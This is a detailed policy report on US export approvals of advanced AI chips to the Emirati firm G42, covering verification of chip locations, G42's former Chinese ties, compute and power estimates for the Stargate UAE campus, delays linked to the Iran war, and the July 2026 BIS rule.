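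Emirati accounts from later in the year are harder to reconcile. On 1 July, Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the framework "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over American chips in the UAE. But a few days earlier, at a Pax Silica summit, the UAE had "proposed" a platform with much the same functions, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. That proposal may have been to extend G42's system to other countries. However, the UAE embassy's overview, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which covers events after Almheiri's article, says only that G42 "is piloting" the system.

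The safest reading is that the system was a pilot as of mid-2026. The American statements from February and March do not describe a working system, and Almheiri was writing to promote the partnership. It is also unclear who the viewers would be. Helberg spoke of American policymakers, while the embassy referred to "US partners", which could mean companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. A company that sells to G42 would have less reason than BIS to report a problem.

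### Checking where a chip is

The common operating picture would depend partly on telling where a chip is without visiting it. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. Network delays make the chip seem further away than it is, which limits the precision.

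Location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from anywhere in China. The checks can't show who is using a chip. They also can't distinguish between two data centres in the same area, so G42 and its auditors would still need to count racks.

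The other method is attestation, in which a chip sends a cryptographically signed report about itself. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, so the systems named in G42's approval should qualify, but the H100s that G42 bought under Biden would not. Voltgrid also relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A government trying to hide thousands of stolen chips might well have the resources, so a report that a chip is in a permitted place is better evidence that ordinary smugglers haven't moved it than that a state hasn't.

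On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds rent out AI chips to other users, which seems to describe Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary. Nvidia had introduced the tool as an option in 2025, and it covered more than 100,000 chips by the time of the announcement. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

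Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to customers that refused. It also did not say whether BIS would get the data outside audits. The tool will cover only Nvidia's products, but G42 also has licences for chips from AMD and Cerebras. A bill in Congress would legally require location checks on advanced chips.

### How far to trust G42

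Most of these controls either belong to G42 or rely on its cooperation, so their effectiveness depends on whether the company wants them to work. For several years, American officials had reason to doubt that it did.

Huawei, which is under US sanctions, used to supply G42 with servers and other data centre equipment. G42 also worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and, in late 2023, held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A notable part of its work with Chinese companies was in AI research, according to Fortune. A November 2023 New York Times investigation, summarised by Fortune, reported that American national security officials had raised a concern with both the company and the UAE's intelligence officials: Beijing might be spying on the United States through its ties to G42. They also warned that China might have used G42 to get advanced AI technology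 and, through donated Covid tests, genetic data on Americans.

These were warnings and suspicions, and the evidence behind them is not public. Xiao said at the time that G42 made sure no sensitive information leaked from its data centres. But the accusations were specific enough to matter for chips, because they concerned hidden access that counting racks would not detect. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, called for an investigation of G42.

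Xiao announced in December 2023 that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. He added that the Chinese companies were not leaders in AI anyway. Semafor's sources said that G42 removed every part with ties to China from its older data centres, including unplugged parts.

Accounts differ on when G42 sold its Chinese investments. Semafor wrote that G42 divested from Chinese firms in November 2023, while Fortune still listed the ByteDance shares among G42's holdings on 7 December. G42 may have decided to sell before it completed the sale. Neither outlet names the buyers. Knowing who they were would be useful because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has wide business interests outside the company. A sale to another company he controlled would have removed the shares from G42's books without ending his own connection to China.

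Microsoft's 2024 investment gave an American company insight into G42's operations. The deal gave Brad Smith a seat on the board and included an assurance agreement, which the two companies negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE embassy says the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, the deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Audit rights are more concrete than a board seat, since directors rarely see individual customer accounts, but they may not cover Nvidia chips that G42 owns and runs without Microsoft. As an investor, Microsoft would also lose money if a scandal cut off G42's chip supply.

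At the February 2026 hearing, a Democratic congresswoman asked Helberg about G42's Chinese ties. He replied that they had been severed "to the best of his knowledge". He added that the US government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken verifiable steps whenever Washington raised a concern. His answer is more reassuring than G42's own statements because American agencies have intelligence that outsiders don't. But Helberg was promoting the partnership, and he did not publish the assessment.

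The UAE as a whole has not cut itself off from China and shows no sign of wanting to. China was its largest non-oil trading partner in 2023, with $81 billion of trade, and Chinese companies and citizens do much legitimate business there. G42 therefore has to maintain a strict separation from China in a country that otherwise welcomes Chinese customers. The separation is still possible, but screening customers and their owners is harder than it would be in a country with few Chinese firms.

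No US agency is publicly known to have found that chips were diverted from G42's licensed sites. This counts in the company's favour because it has had licensed Nvidia chips since 2024. It is weaker evidence about remote access, because no hardware goes missing and BIS would have trouble detecting it from outside. BIS also has limited staff to look for it. When the bureau lifted the licence requirement in July 2026, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) noted that the agency's own head had called its enforcement understaffed.

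## How much computing the approval covered

The Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. If G42 used the whole allowance on Nvidia chips, they would fill about 486 racks and draw about 68 megawatts, roughly a third of the campus's first 200-megawatt phase. The actual figures could differ because G42 also had licences for AMD and Cerebras chips, and Commerce did not explain how it converts those into GB300s.

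### The three suppliers' machines

A GB300 rack contains 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to Nvidia. Links inside the rack let the 72 chips exchange data fast enough to work on one model together. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory for each chip, so the rack has about 20 terabytes, enough to hold a very large model and serve many users at once. The GB300 has more memory than its predecessor, the GB200, and is faster at arithmetic on very short, imprecise numbers, which suits inference. Its speed on the longer numbers that developers mostly use for training is the same.

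Cerebras makes its processor from almost an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other chipmakers cut into many separate chips. The memory sits on the wafer beside the computing cores, so data reaches them with little delay. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that the CS-3 machine can generate about 2,000 tokens a second for each user of a leading model, compared with a realistic 100 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The CS-4, launched in August 2026, runs the same wafer at twice the speed.

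But a wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, less than a sixth of the memory of one GB300 chip, so large models have to be spread over many wafers. Xie and colleagues calculate that running one model of 1.6 trillion parameters for 256 simultaneous long requests takes around 40 Cerebras systems and a megawatt of power.

AMD's Instinct chips are much more like Nvidia's. Each is a separate chip with its own large memory, and operators install them in networked servers. Cisco (2025) announced in October that G42 would build a large cluster of AMD's MI350X chips with Cisco's networking equipment. CXO Insight Middle East adds that the chips would go into Cisco servers.

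Only Cerebras has published which of its models G42 may receive. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) disclosed licences to export its CS-2, CS-3 and "future CS-4" systems to G42 and to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The CS-3 replaced the CS-2 in 2024, so at least some of these licences probably predate the November 2025 approval. If so, the machines they cover may not count towards the allowance of 35,000. The university's machines presumably don't count either, since Commerce gave the allowance to G42.

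G42 could presumably buy actual GB300s, since it would be odd to measure an approval in a product the buyer couldn't have. The MI350X is a reasonable guess for the licensed AMD model because G42 had announced a cluster of them three weeks before the approval, but neither AMD nor G42 has confirmed the model.

G42 had been looking for suppliers besides Nvidia since at least the summer of 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025), which did not explain why. Some obvious reasons are that Nvidia's customers compete for limited production and that a buyer with alternatives can negotiate a better price. G42 also knew Cerebras's machines well. It had used a network of them in the United States to train its Arabic language model, Jais, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025).

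Buying from several American companies does not protect G42 against a change of policy in Washington, because all of them need the US government's permission.

### What counts as "equivalent to" a GB300

In *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Varma interprets the limit as one on computing power, whatever the brand of chip. The most likely measure is total processing performance (TPP), the score that US rules already use to decide which chips are advanced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, the instructions for licence applications, requires exporters to add up the TPP of all the chips they want to ship. BIS also uses TPP to compare brands. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, set a threshold of 21,000 TPP and gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples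 of chips below it.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rules use the chip's highest score. A GB300 does 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a score of 60,000, and about 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 40,000. At 60,000 each, 35,000 chips come to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole UAE.

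If Commerce does convert by TPP, the number of chips G42 could buy depends heavily on which ones it chooses. It could buy 100,000 chips with a TPP just under 21,000, because each would count as about a third of a GB300. If it waited for a newer, faster Nvidia model, it could buy fewer than 35,000.

Cerebras's wafers are harder to convert. The company advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for its current wafer, which would make one wafer worth 33 GB300 chips. But ServeTheHome (2026) describes this as a "sparse" figure, which assumes the processor can skip many multiplications by zero. TPP counts "dense" arithmetic, with nothing skipped, so the wafer's official score should be lower than the advertised figure implies.

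TPP also leaves out a chip's memory speed, which is the main reason to buy a Cerebras machine, so two purchases with the same total TPP could be good for very different things. BIS seems to recognise the problem, since its January rule added a separate limit on memory speed.

G42 may not have been free to mix brands as it liked. According to the application instructions, BIS generally limits a licence to the quantity on the purchase order submitted with it. If that applied here, each supplier would have needed a licence for a set number of its own products, and G42 could not have turned an unused Nvidia allowance into AMD chips without a new application. But the instructions still mention the Diffusion Rule's country allocations, so they may not match what BIS does now. Deep News reported from Xiao's Davos interview that the first shipment would include products from all three companies.

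A100 equivalents are easy to mistake for actual chips. Fortune (2025) reported Microsoft's 21,500 equivalents from the Biden years as more than 21,000 actual chips. In September 2025, Microsoft won licences for 60,400 more equivalents, which would be only about 5,000 GB300 chips if the company used TPP to calculate them. On that basis, G42's approval two months later was about seven times as large.

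### From chips to megawatts

In May 2025 Nellis, reporting for Reuters, cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a GB300 rack uses about 140 kilowatts. The estimate is plausible because the rack's 72 chips are rated at 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 100 kilowatts together, and the rack also powers ordinary processors and networking.

At 72 chips per rack, the 35,000 approved chips would fill 486 racks, which would draw 68 megawatts at 140 kilowatts each. If all 200 megawatts of the first phase went to racks, it would hold about 1,430 of them, or 103,000 chips. G42's approval therefore covered 34% of the first phase's capacity.

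This assumes that all 200 megawatts are available for computing. If they also have to run the cooling, fewer racks will fit. No one has published the campus's cooling needs, but Abu Dhabi is hot, so 20% to 40% on top of the racks' own power is a reasonable range to test. The approved chips would then need between 82 megawatts, or 41% of the site's first phase, and 95 megawatts, or 48%.

A larger uncertainty is what the US Commerce Department meant by a GB300. It wrote of "35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which most naturally means single chips, and press estimates of the price fit that reading better too. But Nvidia also uses the name for a module that combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips. If Commerce was counting modules, the approval covered 70,000 AI chips and 136 megawatts, about two-thirds of the first phase before cooling.

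The arithmetic is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report in November 2025 that the approved Nvidia chips would be enough for the campus's first phase. They could be enough for G42's part of it if other companies supplied the rest. Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, already had licences for the UAE, and chips that an American company brings in under its own licence don't count against G42's allowance. Semafor had reported in September that Google and Microsoft were the furthest along in talks to rent capacity on the campus, although no one had signed. Without other companies' chips, G42 needed further approvals to fill the first phase. That changed in July 2026, when BIS made G42 and Core42 approved recipients until 6 April 2027, according to Latham & Watkins.

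The gap is far wider for the full 5 gigawatts than for the first phase. The full site would hold about 2.6 million GB300 chips, and the approval covered 1.4% of them. Xiao's plan to add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter would require between 410,000 and about a million chips a year at GB300 power levels. The two governments had reportedly discussed 500,000 chips a year for the whole country, which would just cover the slower pace but only about half of the faster one.

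### How large that is

The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, is the usual unit for comparing AI computing across generations. Nvidia says a GB300 rack has 70 times the AI computing power of a server with eight H100s, which works out to 7.8 H100s for each GB300 chip. This comparison favors the GB300 because it uses the GB300's speed on 4-bit numbers but the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. It is fair for inference that works well with 4-bit numbers, but comparing both chips at 8 bits is more realistic for most training. A comparison by TPP gives a ratio between those two.

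| Basis of comparison | H100s per GB300 chip | 35,000 GB300 chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers on both chips | 2.5 | 88,000 |
| TPP | 3.8 | 133,000 |
| 4-bit numbers on the GB300, 8-bit on the H100 | 7.8 | 272,000 |

The middle row is probably the best single figure. It also fits Bloomberg's May 2025 report that G42's share of the planned chips would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. If that share was 100,000 chips a year for three years, Bloomberg's sources were counting each chip as 3.3 to 5 H100s.

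TrendForce also reported that annual share. At 140 kilowatts a rack, 100,000 GB300 chips would draw 194 megawatts, almost exactly the size of the first phase. The reported plan would therefore have let G42 fill about 200 megawatts of new capacity a year with its own chips, and the November approval gave it enough for about four months at that rate.

The 133,000 H100s equal about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into mainland China by the end of 2025. Even if Chinese customers had ended up using every chip G42 was allowed to buy, China's computing power would have grown by less than a tenth, on Epoch's estimates. A single company with that much computing could still train a powerful model, so security conditions would matter even for an approval of this size.

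The approval was also modest next to American data centres. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reported that Core42 already ran a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York, which could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. That would be nearly three times the 68 megawatts needed for all the chips Commerce approved for Abu Dhabi. But 68 megawatts is a lot for one computer. Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee and one of the fastest in the world, runs on less than 40.

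### What the chips would cost

Reuters, in a report carried by the radio station KFGO, valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at an estimated $1 billion but noted that prices vary. That is about $29,000 a chip. G42 would probably pay more, since a working rack also needs ordinary processors, networking and cooling equipment.

Costs per megawatt suggest a somewhat higher figure. Patel and colleagues put the cost of 500 megawatts of AMD equipment for Saudi Arabia's Humain at about $10 billion, or $20 million a megawatt. Xie and colleagues put the cost of Cerebras systems that draw about a megawatt at more than $20 million. At $20 million a megawatt, 68 megawatts of equipment would cost about $1.4 billion.

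A reasonable estimate for the computing equipment is therefore $1 billion to $1.4 billion, excluding the land, buildings and power supply. Equipping the whole first phase at the same prices would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion.

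## When the chips arrived and what they were installed in

On 8 May 2026, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, told a technology conference in Washington that the first batch of advanced chips had reached his country and more were on the way. He spoke three and a half months after Xiao's interview in Davos, which is within the "next few months" in the listing of Bloomberg's story but about six weeks later than the "couple of months" in Reddy's account.

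Al Otaiba gave no delivery date in the speech, so the chips may have arrived well before it. Essaid, in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, wrote of "Friday's arrival", and Friday was the day of the announcement. Hussain, in *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’*, dated the arrival to "earlier this month". Both writers could have based their dates on the speech. The chips arrived by 8 May at the latest, and Xiao may have met even the stricter version of his forecast.

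### The first batch

Al Otaiba also did not say how many chips had arrived, who made them, who owned them or where they were. The full text of his remarks is in the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026).

Nvidia made the chips, according to a later overview of the partnership by the UAE Embassy. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* adds that the delivery included both ordinary processors and AI chips. This fits the GB300, which combines the two. Hussain identifies the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's family, but he links them to the November 2025 approval, so he may have inferred the model from that approval.

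None of these accounts confirms a delivery from AMD or Cerebras, although Deep News had reported from Davos that the first shipment would include products from both companies as well as Nvidia. The AMD and Cerebras products may have shipped separately, later or without publicity, and a few Cerebras machines would attract much less attention than Nvidia's chips.

G42 is the most likely owner of the chips. Al Otaiba mentioned the November approval just before he announced the delivery, and G42 was the only buyer in the UAE named in it. However, Microsoft and Oracle also had licences to bring Nvidia chips into the country, and Al Otaiba, as an ambassador promoting the partnership, might have counted their shipments too.

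The location is harder to guess. Al Otaiba said in the same speech that the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", so the main site was not yet running. The chips could have been in its halls being installed and tested, in storage, or in another of G42's data centres. Ten GB300 racks draw about 1.4 megawatts, so a small batch would have fitted into many existing buildings.

Al Otaiba most likely used "first batch" to mean the first batch under the November approval, since the UAE already had advanced Nvidia chips. Microsoft had been accumulating them there since the Biden administration, and Computer Weekly's *Oracle deploys the Middle East’s first AI supercluster to power sovereign AI* describes a cluster of Blackwell chips that Oracle had already installed in its Abu Dhabi cloud region.

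Emirati officials may not count chips that American companies own. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). But Microsoft alone had reported the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, which would be about 7,000 chips even if all of them were the faster H100s and H200s.

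### Aleria's chips

Another Emirati company, Aleria, announced a large purchase of Nvidia systems in March 2026, but most of the chips were for the United States. Aleria's *8,640 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs to power sovereign AI workloads in US* (2026) announced that the company would install 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips there and planned to expand to 16,000. The UAE would get 28 racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, or 2,016 chips at 72 per rack.

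The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026) and UAE Preferred's *Aleria Rolls Out Sovereign Nvidia AI Systems Across US and UAE* describe the same split. Essaid's article is less clear, because it presents the Aleria deal as part of an effort to build AI systems inside the UAE but mentions only the Blackwell Ultra chips. A reader could easily conclude that all the chips were going to Abu Dhabi.

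The chips belong to Aleria, not G42, although the two companies have close ties. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the International Holding Company, of which Aleria is an affiliate. The November approval gave its UAE allowance to G42, so Aleria presumably needed a separate licence for the Vera Rubin racks when it made its announcement.

Aleria's business is "sovereign AI", systems that a country runs under its own laws instead of through a foreign cloud provider. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, told Essaid that about 30% of AI uses need this, and that these are the most critical. UAE Preferred reports that Aleria's infrastructure is "already operational" in both countries. That could refer to older equipment, so it doesn't show that the Vera Rubin racks have arrived.

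### The campus and its builders

The UAE-US AI Campus is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops whose presence later became a problem for the project. The campus's location was not publicly known until two people confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026).

Most accounts, including Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), put the site at 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), but Kamel gives 19.2 square kilometres. Hassan Al Naqbi, the chief executive of Khazna, has said that the 10 square miles are for an "entire AI ecosystem" that includes industry, research and logistics. The smaller figure may exclude some of these uses.

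Khazna is building Stargate UAE in five phases of about 200 megawatts each. Its method, which it calls "design-to-build", overlapped stages that builders often do one after another. By October 2025, work on the structures was well advanced while engineers were still finalising the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Production of the main modular components had also begun. A factory can make modules while other crews lay the foundations.

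Khazna had also finished buying its "long-lead" equipment, meaning items that take many months to arrive, such as large transformers and generators. Ordering early was sensible because these orders often decide when a data centre can open. It also helped protect Khazna from the war that began four months later, although the company had received only its first mechanical systems by then.

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the site with satellite images. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025. By 16 November, two buildings of about 100 megawatts each were partly complete, and Epoch saw no clear evidence that work on others had begun. Three weeks later, Al Mubarak said that more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

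Inc. Arabia's *The UAE unveils the world’s biggest AI campus outside the US* describes the roles of the six companies in Stargate UAE. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems. Cisco provides the network and its security, using a "zero-trust" design that checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the network. SoftBank's role is vague. The Japanese investment group, a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in the original Stargate venture in the United States, will "take part".

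This arrangement could satisfy Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's condition that an approved American company run the chips. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, but Oracle could own some of them under its own licences.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as half of an exchange in which the UAE also invests in Stargate data centres in the United States. The Straits Times puts the cost of the Abu Dhabi cluster at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. That $7.6 billion is about twice the $3 billion to $4 billion that the computing equipment for that phase would cost at the prices in earlier press and analyst reports. Buildings, power and cooling probably explain some of the gap, but the earlier prices may also be too low.

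G42 plans to power the campus with nuclear, solar and natural gas, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. On that basis, the first 200 megawatts would add about 1%. A national electricity shortage is therefore unlikely to delay the first phase, though it could limit later ones.

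G42 had made less progress on the other 4 gigawatts of the campus. Its acting head of global affairs, Talal Al Kaissi, said in October 2025 that the company was in "deep discussions" with other large American cloud companies about that capacity, Maccioni reported for Reuters. The same month, Semafor listed Google, Microsoft and AMD among the companies in advanced talks.

### The opening date

In May 2025, the companies first promised to open Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Since then, officials and executives have repeated, narrowed or loosened the opening date.

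| When | Who | When the first 200 megawatts would open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI and its partners | 2026 | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Talal Al Kaissi, G42 | "next year" | Maccioni |
| December 2025 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala | Third quarter of 2026 | Kamel |
| January 2026 | Peng Xiao, G42 | Next couple of months | Reddy |
| May 2026 | Yousef Al Otaiba, UAE ambassador | "very soon" | UAE Embassy |
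| October 2026 | G42 | 2026, with no date | EconoTimes |

Xiao's forecast was by far the earliest. Less than seven weeks before Davos, Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala and sits on G42's board, had expected the first phase to be ready between July and September. Both men had good access to the project, but their dates were several months apart. According to Reddy, Xiao was talking about the whole 200 megawatts, which makes it less likely that he meant the first racks switching on while Al Mubarak meant the finished site.

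Judging by the satellite images, Xiao's date looked optimistic even at the time. The two buildings were only partly complete in mid-November 2025, five months after land clearing began. To open by late March, Khazna would have had to finish them, install the power and cooling, and receive and test tens of thousands of chips in about four months. The first chips may not have arrived until May.

Al Naqbi had given a slower timetable in October 2025. He said that Khazna would be building out the "first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, which meant until some time between April and October 2027. He may have meant more than the first 200 megawatts, because on the same day G42 was still promising to deliver those in 2026.

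The third quarter of 2026 also passed without an opening. On 17 November, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a vendor's press release carried by IT Business Net, still described the first phase as due "this year". Epoch AI's entry, updated the next day, listed the site as under construction with no computing power in operation. By early December, there was no known announcement of an opening. Xiao's date had passed more than eight months earlier, and a few weeks remained to meet the original promise of 2026.

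Epoch AI's entry is weaker evidence than it looks. Its latest image of the site is a year old, so Epoch has not seen the buildings standing idle. It bases its estimate of a December 2026 opening partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025 the Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one, but were going up faster. The Ajman project is more than a year late and now due in December 2026, when Epoch expects both to be ready. Another delay at Ajman would be a reason to doubt the Stargate date too.

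OpenAI already runs its models on chips in the UAE, but this doesn't mean that Stargate UAE has opened. In November 2026 OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi government announced a system that helps officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the system runs on chips in data centres inside the country. These chips could be in Oracle's or Microsoft's existing data centres, and a pilot of this kind needs only a tiny fraction of 200 megawatts.

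The UAE Embassy's overview gives a much larger figure, with the campus's "first 500-megawatts" coming online in 2026. In June 2026, Gulf Construction also attributed a 500-megawatt first phase to officials, in an article about a meeting between Al Mubarak and Lutnick that the embassy had publicised in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). But Al Otaiba had spoken of 200 megawatts only a month earlier, and G42 gave the same figure in October.

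The 500-megawatt figure is hard to believe for the campus alone. Epoch AI assumes that each 100-megawatt building takes about a year and a half to build, and in November 2025 it could see only two buildings. Three more started after that would not be ready until mid-2027. The figure could include buildings elsewhere on the campus that Epoch did not examine, or data centres in other parts of the UAE, but neither the embassy nor Gulf Construction explains it.

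Xiao also planned to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter after the first phase, a pace that would complete the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster within a year of that phase opening. In October 2025, Al Naqbi was aiming for the full gigawatt within three years, although Varghese, in *New update on Stargate UAE*, described the timeline as unconfirmed. Epoch's median estimate for completion is January 2028. Even its optimistic case, in which work on eight more buildings started together in December 2025, puts completion in the third quarter of 2027.

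### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026, a month after Xiao's interview, with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, including the UAE. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

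In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map supposedly marking the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The threat was credible because Iran had already attacked Al Dhafra Air Base, close to the campus. Hussain also reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeatedly targeted large Emirati data centres built with American companies. None of these accounts reports damage to Stargate UAE itself.

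A data centre is difficult to defend because it is large and cannot move. Cutting the power or disabling the cooling is enough to stop the chips working, particularly in Abu Dhabi's heat. A 5-gigawatt campus would also put most of the country's AI computing in one place, beside a base that Iran had other reasons to attack.

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the attacks started. Al Otaiba acknowledged this in his May speech, saying the country would "harden what needs hardening" in its data centres, energy facilities and logistics hubs. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the whole 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country.

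The same sources said officials were considering protecting some data centres by putting them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. Other likely measures, they said, were drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it was, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

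Aleria reached a similar conclusion. Leandri said the company had been "thinking maybe of doing one centre" but now had to spread its systems out, especially for security. Paul Bloch, a co-founder of Aleria's American storage supplier DDN, said that if several sites held copies of the same data, a customer could lose one site without losing everything.

Spreading out the sites also has drawbacks. Spare capacity that can take over from a damaged site is expensive to build and may go mostly unused in normal times. Distance is also a problem for training a large model, which usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. It matters less for inference, since each site can answer its own users' requests. A spread-out design therefore fits Xiao's view that most future demand will come from inference, but it is less useful to a company that wants one enormous training cluster.

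It would also make the security conditions on American chips harder to check. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and satellite images would show little of a data centre inside a mountain.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that its details were under "continuous review". Both could be true if the first phase was continuing and the rest of the plan was still open. OpenAI reported "good progress". Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions. In May, Marc Domenech, its vice president for enterprise in the Middle East, had told Essaid that the war was making customers keener on local AI systems, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

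Essaid says the war also disrupted supply chains, but gives no details about the campus. The delivery Al Otaiba announced in May shows that at least some chips arrived during the conflict. Chips are relatively easy to move because they are valuable enough to send by air. Transformers, cooling equipment and building materials are much heavier and mostly have to come by sea or road.

No source directly blames the war for the late opening of the first phase. The closest is *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in which the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports that work on the campus continued after the companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war. Those measures could have slowed the work, but the newspaper does not say that they did. Reuters could not determine how far the redesign would affect the project's costs or schedule. G42 has not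 acknowledged a delay, since it still expected to open the first phase in 2026.

The war probably isn't the main reason Xiao's date proved wrong, because the buildings were already too far behind to meet it in November 2025. The war better explains the missed third-quarter date, which Al Mubarak set before the war, while the protective changes to the first phase came after it. But a chip shortage could also have delayed the opening, since G42's approval covered only about a third of the first phase.

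## The July 2026 rule that removed G42's licence requirement until April 2027

G42's November 2025 licence let it buy a limited amount of computing power, on conditions that Commerce did not publish. On 10 July 2026, BIS issued a rule that removed the company's licence requirement for AI chips until 6 April 2027. The rule took effect the same day, without a public comment period.

In the Federal Register of 14 July, BIS estimated that the change would lead to about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. These small savings don't reflect how many chips the change could affect, since a single application can cover tens of thousands.

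Exporters still need a licence to send AI chips to the UAE unless BIS has approved everyone who will receive and use them there. Some news reports wrongly described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free for the whole country, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

### What the rule changed

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups with numbered subdivisions, and a country can belong to several at once. Group D covers countries that raise a particular concern, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4). Group A is mostly for members of international agreements on export controls, and countries in A:5 get some of the most favourable treatment the United States offers.

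For most goods, a country's group determines which "licence exceptions" are available, not whether a licence requirement exists. A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying to BIS. Before July, the UAE was in Group B, which made several exceptions available, but also in D:3 and D:4, which ruled out many of them. For example, BIS says an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to send a military-grade drone to a trade show in the UAE.

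BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which made more licence exceptions available and ended some restrictions on American help with Emirati drone and missile projects. It also added the country to group A:5 and created a list of approved recipients in the UAE, in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. Depending on their entry, listed recipients can get AI chips without a licence, use the main exception for A:5 countries, or both.

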